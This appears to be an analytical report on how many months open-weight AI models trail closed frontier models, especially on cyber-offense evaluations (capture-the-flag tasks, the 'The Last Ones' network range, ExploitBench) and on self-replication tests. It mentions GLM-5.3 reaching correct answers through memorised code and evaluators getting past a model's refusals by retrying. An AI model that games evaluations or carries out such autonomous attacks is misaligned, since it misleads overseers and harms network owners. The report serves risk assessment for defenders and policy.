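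Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, updated the METR comparison in September 2026. It fitted a simplified trend to METR's data and got a lag of about 4.4 months, roughly half of AISI's figure. A lag of that size implies that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. This is thin evidence that the gap on long tasks has narrowed, because METR's current task suite included no Chinese models when louismegatron looked in about April 2026, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Further updates may also be difficult. In METR's November 2026 review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

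Raschka made the newest general estimate on 3 December 2026. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its main index between versions, so Raschka used its Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days before Raschka wrote. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

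| Source | Published | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3.5 |
| AISI | December 2025 | Artificial Analysis index v2.2 | About 4 |
| AISI | December 2025 | METR time horizons | About 8 (upper bound) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| WeirdML team | 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| WeirdML team | 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
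| CAISI | July 2026 | CAISI's own set, for GLM-5.2 | 6.1 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | METR time horizons | About 4.4 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 at release, 3.1 a month later |

The low values come mostly from indices built largely on public benchmarks, and the high ones from private tests. Mozilla's value is the exception. The table cannot be used to track the lag over time, because the tests and methods probably vary more between rows than the lag did.

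### The trend before and after January 2025

In its executive summary, AISI states that the gap narrowed over the previous two years. In Section 7, AISI is more cautious, finding that the gap narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025 and that its size since then depends on the test. It calls the future path uncertain and says it will depend partly on computing power, data and developers' willingness to keep releasing weights. Someone who reads only the summary could easily conclude that the gap was still shrinking in late 2025, which AISI's data did not establish.

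DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025. The WeirdML team also found that the gap was smallest at about that time and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. The two sets share no tests, so their agreement is some evidence that the gap really did stop shrinking and begin to grow.

On other measures, the gap was smallest at other times. On Epoch AI's index, it closed completely in mid-2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, and reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini that September. On the Progress Index, Raschka found that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. These are a few selected releases, but they show no steady narrowing before January 2025 or widening after it.

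Trend lines through such data are fragile. In June 2026 the AI company Doubleword drew one through the lags on the main Artificial Analysis index and found that it reached zero on about 3 December. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) was partly a joke, and it also repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks because a single one gives an incomplete picture. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Another forum post, *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, drew a similar chart with Epoch AI's index and got a noticeably different curve, without the sudden drop at the end.

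The gap in points can also change considerably within a few months. On 1 September 2026 Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the leader on the main Artificial Analysis index. By early December the best open-weight model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis may have changed the index in between, but new closed models alone could have caused much of the difference.

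### From general ability to dangerous capabilities

The evidence from cyber suggests that a general lag is a poor substitute for separate measurements of each dangerous capability. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind overall than on cyber, where CAISI judged it similar to Opus 4.6 of February 2026. Epoch AI found the opposite, with a general lag of four months in May and a cyber lag of six to seven months in October, as listed in *Open-weight models*. Since the two evaluators disagree about which lag is larger, nobody can convert a general lag into a cyber lag by adding or subtracting a few months.

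AISI tests self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, with its own benchmark, RepliBench. The December publication gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, which cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto new machines and keeping it running there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the second quarter of 2025, two models, both closed, had passed 60%. AISI's chart includes open-weight models, but AISI doesn't discuss their scores or calculate a lag from them.

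If self-replication tasks behave like general benchmarks, open-weight models might have reached 60% four to eight months later, between late 2025 and early 2026. The longer end of that range seems more sensible because the tasks look more like METR's, in that the model has to use tools over many steps. AISI also stresses that the tasks are simplified, and that a model that passes them might fail at real self-replication.

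AISI has not published an estimate of how many months open-weight models trail closed ones in chemistry or biology. It has tested closed models on both subjects, with more than 280 open-ended questions in each and separate tests of laboratory instructions and troubleshooting. Models first beat its PhD-level experts on the biology questions in early 2024 and on the chemistry questions in the third quarter of that year. In late 2024 they began to write instructions for experiments that AISI judged feasible.

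In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in the same three subjects, it scored 74.5%, against 79 to 83% for the closed models. Both benchmarks measure scientific knowledge and reasoning, so a high score doesn't show that a model can help someone through a difficult experiment. CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. That test didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't be used to estimate a lag in capability.

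The exact lag may matter less in biology than in cyber, because closed models passed AISI's expert baselines so long ago. Even with a lag of ten months, the top of the private-benchmark range, open-weight models would have reached the biology baseline around the start of 2025 and the chemistry baseline by mid-2025, and produced their first feasible instructions that autumn. These dates are calculated from the lag on general benchmarks, not measured, but all three would be in the past with any plausible lag.

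A general index also scores models as their developers released them, but anyone can train an open-weight model further for a single purpose. AISI found that training models to be persuasive increased their political persuasiveness more than making them larger did, and that smaller open-weight models trained this way could rival larger, more expensive ones. Where cheap extra training improves a capability this much, a lag of four or eight months on general benchmarks may greatly overstate how long defenders have before open-weight models catch up.

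## The July 2026 estimate from cyber tests

AISI has run its own hacking tests since 2023, so it does not have to infer a cyber lag from general benchmarks. For the July 2026 estimate, it used its narrow tasks and its cyber ranges. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a long attack without help. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out.

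| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Look-back lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 months |
| Narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5.0 months |
| Cyber range "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |
| Cyber range "The Last Ones" | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None given (below Sonnet 4.5) | More than about 7 months |

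Both ends of the published range, four and seven months, are results for GLM-5.2. V4-Pro's result on the cyber range falls outside it.

### The narrow tasks

The narrow tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. They test skills such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacking websites and breaking cryptography.

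AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would typically need to complete them. The July test had 18 tasks for technical non-experts, such as a data analyst who knows little about security, and 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field. Another 19 were for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 were for experts with more than ten.

Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, on each attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's cyber tests, the limit covers everything the model reads and writes. A model working through a long task usually rereads its history at every step. If that history averages 100,000 tokens, the model reaches the limit after about 25 steps.

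The full suite has 96 tasks. AISI used 70 of them so that it could compare new models with old ones, presumably because it had not run the older models on the other 26. It keeps the token limit low partly to allow the same comparison. Without the limit, the newest closed models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. Even with it, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. The suite can still separate GLM-5.2 from the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026, but it is too easy to show how far ahead the leading models are.

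GLM-5.2 matched two closed models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the most cyber-capable of February 2026. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5. It occasionally refused tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times, so they probably didn't lower its score much.

The average over all 70 tasks depends mainly on the easier ones, since 43 of the 70 are at the two lowest levels. If a model improved from 20% to 60% on the expert tasks and on nothing else, its overall average would rise by less than 5 points. Two models could therefore have similar averages but differ a good deal in the skills that worry defenders most. This is less of a concern for GLM-5.2, because it matched the February models at every level. AISI doesn't report a comparison by level for V4-Pro.

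The five-month estimate of V4-Pro's lag is also less certain than the four-month estimate for GLM-5.2. Import AI read AISI's chart as placing V4-Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The lag is five months if counted from the release of Opus 4.5, but 8.5 months if counted from that of GPT-5, which V4-Pro had clearly passed. The longer lag would be well within the six to ten months that AISI reports for 2025.

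The pairs stayed the same when AISI used all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens. The higher limit could have changed them, since in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. But the check is coarse, because a pair changes only if an open-weight model's score moves closer to a different closed model's. AISI has not published the scores, so either open-weight model could have gained or lost several points without being matched to a different closed model.

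The security company Irregular, which has worked with AISI on cyber testing, came to a similar view of GLM-5.2. For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), it ran the model on its own servers against three private sets of tests. Irregular judged GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability to be in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it found the model less reliable. On self-contained tasks, it found comparable technical depth.

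### "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company's network of four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and averaged the number of steps it completed. McFadyen and colleagues, who describe the set-up for closed models, say those models were told whether they had finished the whole task but got no feedback on partial progress.

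The network is an easier target than most real ones. It has no defenders watching it and no defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alert. CAISI adds that the designers deliberately built a route through it. By December, AISI had moved on to a range without a planted route, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) called "The Last Ones" a small, weakly defended network. A model that finishes "The Last Ones" could probably attack a neglected small business network by itself once someone had given it access, but the result doesn't show that it could do the same to a well-run bank.

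GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. It averaged 11 steps by CAISI's figures, while Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 when AISI reported on Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months before GLM-5.2 came out.

V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from September 2025 that was behind the cyber frontier when it came out. Closed models were therefore already better on this test in September 2025 than V4-Pro was in April 2026, so V4-Pro's look-back lag must be more than about seven months. AISI has not published enough to show how much more. In its April list of models tested on the range, the most recent model before Sonnet 4.5 is Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, which AISI ran only to 10 million tokens. If V4-Pro performed like Sonnet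 3.7, its lag would be 14 months.

AISI says in its opening summary that both open-weight models perform similarly to frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. For V4-Pro, this is true only on the narrow tasks. The range is fair for the best open-weight model, because GLM-5.2 was the stronger of the two on both tests. But GLM-5.2 had been available to download for only five weeks when AISI and CAISI published their joint results on Kimi K3. In May, the correct estimate of V4-Pro's lag on long attacks would have been more than seven months.

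### What the stall at step 11 does and doesn't show

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has many narrow tasks and only a few ranges. It says results on its other ranges were broadly consistent with these but gives no figures.

The design of a range adds to the problem because the steps come in sequence, so a model that can't get past step 12 is never tested on step 13. The 32 steps therefore provide much less information than 32 separate tasks would, and one hard step can determine how far a model gets. The seven-month end of AISI's estimate depends on about five steps. If GLM-5.2 had averaged 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did, both tests would have given a lag of 4.3 months.

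The closed models' averages are uncertain too. In April, AISI had only five full-length runs each for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the two models it later compared GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with. The July averages are based on ten runs.

A model may stall because it lacks the technical skill for the next step, or it may have the skill but lose track of a long plan, forgetting a password it found earlier or repeating an approach that has already failed. AISI says it can't tell from its data which is the cause. An evaluator could test this by starting the model at step 12, with everything it should have collected by then, and checking whether it continues. AISI doesn't report having tried this.

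Irregular's results support the second explanation for GLM-5.2. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, although it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in. Opus 4.6 and the other closed models did better at completing attacks. Since GLM-5.2's technique on short tasks was about as good as theirs, Irregular concluded that the model's main weakness was carrying out long chains of dependent steps. This makes a planning failure more likely than a missing skill at step 11, but doesn't settle the question, because that step was part of a different test.

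The difference matters for misuse. If a model loses track of what it is doing, someone with modest hacking experience or better software around the model could guide it through an attack. Neither would help much if the model couldn't write the exploit. If GLM-5.2's problem is mostly persistence, the four-month lag on the narrow tasks is the better guide to what it could do with a competent person in charge, and the seven-month lag is the better guide to what it could do alone.

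Poor persistence is not a fixed trait of open-weight models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 considerably more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions.

### What the tests cost

The open-weight models cost less to run than the closed models they matched, and V4-Pro cost far less. The ratios below are calculated from AISI's figures.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
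|---|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens: Opus 4.5 or 4.6 against GLM-5.2 | $85 | $46 | 1.8 |
| Range run of 100 million tokens: Opus 4.5 or 4.6 against V4-Pro | $85 | $1.19 | 71 |
| Narrow task: Opus 4.6 against GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Narrow task: Opus 4.5 against V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

The narrow-task figures cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. This keeps the comparison fair but limits it to tasks that were easy for both. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the others. At the Opus models' average on the range, 85 cents per million tokens, one attempt of 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2, so $15.17 probably covers several attempts or comes from the runs with the higher limit. AISI doesn't say which, but the ratios are valid either way if it treated both models the same.

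All these costs are based on the developers' advertised prices. AISI warns that its real costs may have differed because it ran the open-weight models through other providers. The prices are also an imperfect guide to an attacker's costs. DeepSeek can monitor its service and cut off a criminal who pays it $1.19 for a run. Running the model privately avoids that, but requires renting or buying enough hardware for a large model. GLM-5.2, for example, has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular.

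AISI gave every model the same number of tokens. If it had given every model the same amount of money instead, the open-weight models would have had more tokens and might have looked closer to the frontier. In AISI's earlier work on token limits, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. V4-Pro's 45-fold price advantage on narrow tasks would pay for more than five doublings, which would help only if the model could use the extra tokens.

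An attacker could also buy 71 runs of V4-Pro on the range for the price of one Opus run. If each run independently had a 1% chance of finishing, 71 runs would give a 51% chance of finishing at least once. Ten runs are too few to rule out a success rate that low. But if V4-Pro gets stuck at the same step every time, its chance is zero no matter how many runs the attacker buys. V4-Pro's average is below Sonnet 4.5's, which suggests something closer to this case.

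### Whether light elicitation understates the open-weight models

Elicitation is work on prompts, tools and budgets to get the best performance from a model. AISI did none specifically for GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro, and a determined attacker would do more. AISI says that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" the most that open-weight models can do.

One outside test suggests the effect may be larger than "slightly". *deepseek v4 thinks different* describes a trial of V4-Pro on ten penetration-testing scenarios, in which a model has to find and exploit a vulnerability by itself. V4-Pro tended to approach the scenarios differently from GLM 5.1, an earlier open-weight model. Together they found and exploited more vulnerabilities than either did alone, and matched Opus 4.7, a closed model newer than any that AISI paired with V4-Pro. They also had twice the tokens of either model alone. The trial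 shows that a resourceful attacker can get more out of open-weight models than AISI did, but the lag may not be shorter, because two different closed models working together might have gained as much.

AISI deliberately uses a simple agent scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. Such light elicitation lowers the scores of closed models as well as open-weight ones, so the estimated lag is too long only if stronger elicitation would have helped the open-weight models more. It may have, because AISI has spent years testing mostly closed models and its tools probably suit them better.

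This objection weakens the seven-month end of the estimate, which comes from the range, more than the four-month end, which comes from the narrow tasks. If better prompting lifted GLM-5.2 on the narrow tasks from the level of Opus 4.6 to that of GPT-5.4, released in March, its lag would fall from 4.3 months to 3.4. The lag would fall much further only if GLM-5.2 matched Mythos Preview. On the range, moving up by a single Anthropic release, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, would cut the lag by 2.4 months.

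The evidence on token limits points the other way. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten closed models they examined on AISI's narrow tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five were still improving at 100 million. AISI's scores are therefore lower bounds for nearly every model. The effect on the lag depends on which models would gain most from a higher limit, and among closed models the newer ones gained most. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's time horizon, measured at 80% reliability, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the current frontier, the same increase lengthened it from roughly 2 hours to 14. Over the past year, the trend in frontier time horizons was about 60% steeper with the higher limit.

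Those comparisons cover frontier models, so they can't show whether open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens. The July tests are the only direct evidence, and nothing in them suggests that a tight token limit held the open-weight models back. Allowing 20 times as many tokens on the narrow tasks did not change the pairs. The limit on the range was 40 times as high as on the narrow tasks, yet the open-weight models were further behind there, and GLM-5.2 needed fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7. A low limit may even make the gap look smaller than it is, by stopping the newest closed models before they finish the longest tasks.

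### Whether the gap has narrowed since 2025

AISI says the new lag is shorter than its 2025 estimate of six to ten months. Outsiders can't check the earlier estimate because AISI describes the work behind it only as similar internal testing. AISI has also left out the names and scores of the open-weight models, the closed models it compared them with, the token limit and the number of attempts.

AISI also doesn't say whether the 2025 estimate covers only narrow tasks or cyber ranges as well, which affects how much the lag has changed. If it covers only narrow tasks, the comparable figure for 2026 is four to five months, and the lag has roughly halved, from a midpoint of eight months to 4.5. If it includes cyber ranges, the 2026 figure should include V4-Pro's lag on "The Last Ones", which is more than seven months and could be much longer. The estimates for the two years would then overlap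 heavily, and the evidence that the lag has narrowed would come mostly from one model, GLM-5.2.

The first reading seems more likely because AISI makes the comparison with 2025 directly after reporting the narrow-task results, and it chose the 70 tasks to allow historical comparisons. AISI could settle which reading is right by publishing the 2025 models' scores on those tasks, which wouldn't reveal anything about the tasks.

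Even on that reading, two models are weak evidence of a trend. They came from two companies within eight weeks of each other, and one of them trails by either five or 8.5 months, depending on which closed model's release the lag is measured from. The lag of the best open-weight model also depends on when models happen to be released, so a few strong releases from Chinese developers in one spring could look like a lasting change. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, later put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. That is a different measure, but it does not support a continuing decline in the lag. AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change. It is reasonable to believe that GLM-5.2 was closer to the closed cyber frontier of its day than open-weight models had been in 2025, but any claim that this was the start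 of a trend is a guess.

### The jumps of April 2026

GLM-5.2 matched closed models from just before the largest improvements AISI had seen. On "The Last Ones", the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 steps, six more than Opus 4.6, and was the first model to finish the attack. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing the whole attack on average, according to The Decoder's reading of AISI's chart in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. GLM-5.2 completed about a third of it.

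The gap of about seven months on this test is measured to Opus 4.5, the model that GLM-5.2 equalled. The Decoder also describes it as the gap to the leading closed systems, but no open-weight model had yet matched those.

AISI's range therefore can't be used to predict when open-weight models will repeat the April jumps, as AISI warns. Doing so would mean assuming that the April improvements were no harder to copy than earlier ones. The July tests provide no evidence on this, because neither open-weight model had come close to the level reached in April.

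## How the cyber estimate compares with later tests and other evaluators

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Nobody outside AISI can repeat the tests behind that estimate, but anyone can run the same open-weight models on other tasks, and CAISI did so that month. By December, several groups had tested two stronger open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and AISI had published results for closed models that were far better than any it had tested in July.

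### CAISI's scale

For cyber, as for its overall ratings, CAISI uses item response theory to put all models on one scale. Every model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and every task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))*

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI plots ability in points, with 400 points equal to a tenfold change in the odds of success. If one model is *d* points above another, its odds on any task are higher by a factor of

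*10^(d/400)*

For example, a model that solves a task 20% of the time has odds of 0.25. A model 400 points higher has odds of 2.5 and solves the same task 71% of the time. A model 100 points higher than the first solves it 31% of the time.

CAISI's cyber scale uses two current benchmarks and older results from two others, Cybench and CVE-Bench. The first current benchmark, ExploitBench, has 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn 16 flags for each vulnerability, from reproducing a crash up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run code of their choice on the target. The score is the share of flags earned. The second, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, and the score is the share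 solved. CAISI's July 2026 scores, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

If all the tasks in a benchmark were equally hard, these scores would put Mythos Preview about 280 points above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and 190 points above it on CTF-Archive. The true gaps are probably larger, because a mix of easy and hard tasks shrinks the differences between average scores.

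On the full scale, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 to have similar cyber ability. AISI had paired the same two models on its narrow tasks, so both evaluators' results give GLM-5.2 a look-back lag of 4.3 months. This agreement gives the estimate some support because CAISI used different tasks and ran the model on its own servers, while AISI used outside providers. But the two tests aren't fully independent, since CAISI used Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. CAISI's result also has no bearing on AISI's seven-month figure, because neither benchmark involves attacking a whole network.

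Putting every model on one scale hides differences between skills. By the same rough conversion, Mythos Preview is about 115 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but about 40 points behind it on CTF-Archive. CAISI's formula cannot represent this reversal, because it assumes that the more able model is more likely to succeed on every task. A model's rating therefore depends on which tests are used, and a rating based on only one test could easily differ by 100 points from one based on a fuller set.

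### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was given only one of the tests in CAISI's scale. AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of the model on 23 July, before Moonshot AI released the weights. The hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

In these tests, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading closed models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models.

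It also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

The assessment contains no lag in months, and AISI and CAISI don't explain why. The most likely reason is that Kimi K3's rating is too uncertain. CAISI gives it a wider confidence interval than the other models' ratings because it comes from ExploitBench alone. Any error in the rating would carry over into the lag.

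On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, just above Opus 4.6's 16 and well below Mythos Preview's 22. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 to 27 July, when Kimi K3's weights were due, gives a rough look-back lag of 5.7 months, a month less than GLM-5.2's lag on the same test. If the measure is whether a model can ever finish the attack, the count starts from Mythos Preview, the first model to do so, and the lag is 3.6 months. Both figures are uncertain because each model made only ten attempts.

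### GLM-5.3 and exploit building

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

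Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, concluded that other models now had abilities similar to Mythos Preview's, and that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in how governments treat open-weight models, so its view needs outside support. Most of that support comes from ExploitBench, on which several groups have tested the GLM models.

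| Evaluator | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Closed model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 8 July | 21.4% | – | Mythos Preview, 57.2% |
| AISI and CAISI, 23 July | 24% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |
| CAISI, September | – | About 61% (best of three attempts) | – |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | Opus 4.8, 32.6% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | – |

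The Japanese figures come from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a news article on an evaluation that Japan's AI safety institute published on 30 October. The article also gives CAISI's September score. It lists both evaluators' results as points out of 16, which this report converts to percentages.

The Japanese institute's first score for GLM-5.3, 0.61 out of 16, was far too low and well below its predecessor's. The institute checked the logs and found that the model had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploits it wrote for them earned nothing. The test software had also kept the model's reasoning in only 6.4% of exchanges. The institute then changed three settings at once, mainly to let the model see its earlier reasoning at each new step, and the score rose to 8.34. It couldn't tell which change had mattered most.

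A mistake in the settings can therefore reverse the ranking of two models. To guard against this, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the developer's recommended settings, including the one that preserves the model's reasoning.

Settings may also explain why GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's first report and 24% in the joint one two weeks later, a difference neither report explains. The Japanese institute's changes raised GLM-5.2's score by 3.5 percentage points, so a smaller change could produce a difference of 2.6 points. Chance could also explain some of it. The difference is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview.

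GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. With one attempt per task, it scored 52% in the Japanese test and 54% in Z.ai's own, against CAISI's 57% for Mythos Preview. On CAISI's scale, that puts GLM-5.3 20 to 40 points behind, compared with about 280 for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own score for GLM-5.3 was 61%, higher than Mythos Preview's, but it counted the best of three attempts, which raises any model's score, so the comparison may not be fair.

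At the hardest level, GLM-5.3 still trailed July's closed leaders. In the Japanese test, it achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for those leaders and none for Kimi K3 in July. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier, which includes code execution, on eight tasks, and Opus 4.8 reached it on one. The institute had not rerun Opus 4.8 with the revised settings, so GLM-5.3's lead over it may be somewhat exaggerated.

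Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5, a later closed model from Anthropic, shows a similar pattern. According to Baptista and Chen, the two models scored about the same on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm security flaws (84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5). GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, completing 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours helped Mythos 5 more, which suggests that GLM-5.3's disadvantage grows on harder problems.

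A high score on ExploitBench is limited evidence of real hacking ability, because the vulnerabilities are public and a model may have seen the patches, analyses or even exploits in training. Irregular found signs of this in a separate test, in which models looked for flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation inflates the scores of both open and closed models and doesn't necessarily distort the measured lag.

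ExploitBench also tests V8 by itself, whereas a real browser has further defences, such as a sandbox that confines a successful exploit. But Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working one-click exploits for six releases of a full browser, Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The model didn't have to find the flaws, because it started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

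The Japanese institute's conclusions show how quickly such evidence goes out of date. On 2 October, after testing GLM-5.2, it reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. Four weeks later, it reversed that conclusion after testing a model that had been available since August.

### GLM-5.3 on long attacks

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on the 13 multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, where GLM-5.2 had completed none. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once. Pogorelec reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 moved between machines on simulated networks and wrote and repaired its own tools. So the weakness Irregular had seen in GLM-5.2, losing track during long chains of steps, had lessened within about two months.

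GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular used a more generous measure for GLM-5.3, counting every scenario it completed at least once. It completed three of the 13, so its average success rate would be only 23% even if it had succeeded on every attempt at those three.

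Irregular compared GLM-5.3's progress to the progress it had seen in closed models, which began with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and continued in 2026. GLM-5.3's look-back lag on long attacks is about eight months if it resembles GPT-5.2, and shorter if it resembles one of the later models.

### How long Mythos Preview stayed unmatched

If GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score counts as a match, Mythos Preview went unmatched for 3.8 to 4.8 months, depending on which day in August is used as the end date. GLM-5.2 took about as long to match Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was a much larger advance.

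Open-weight models must therefore have made a large jump of their own. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3's lead over GLM-5.2 was equivalent to about 245 points on CAISI's scale. Z.ai made this gain in roughly two months by further training the same base model. This weakens the argument that unusually large advances in closed models will take unusually long to copy, although it is only one case and mainly covers exploit building.

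These results don't establish that any open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview on long attacks. Kimi K3 averaged five fewer steps than Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones". GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios in a different test, but that result can't be converted into steps. If no match had occurred by 5 December, the matching lag would already be about eight months, longer than any lag in AISI's July range.

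### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month cyber lag, published on 16 October, comes from its cyber index. An earlier version of the index, which Epoch AI used in its analysis of Mythos Preview, combined benchmarks through a modified form of the method behind Epoch AI's general index. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can build exploits, so the index should broadly agree with ExploitBench.

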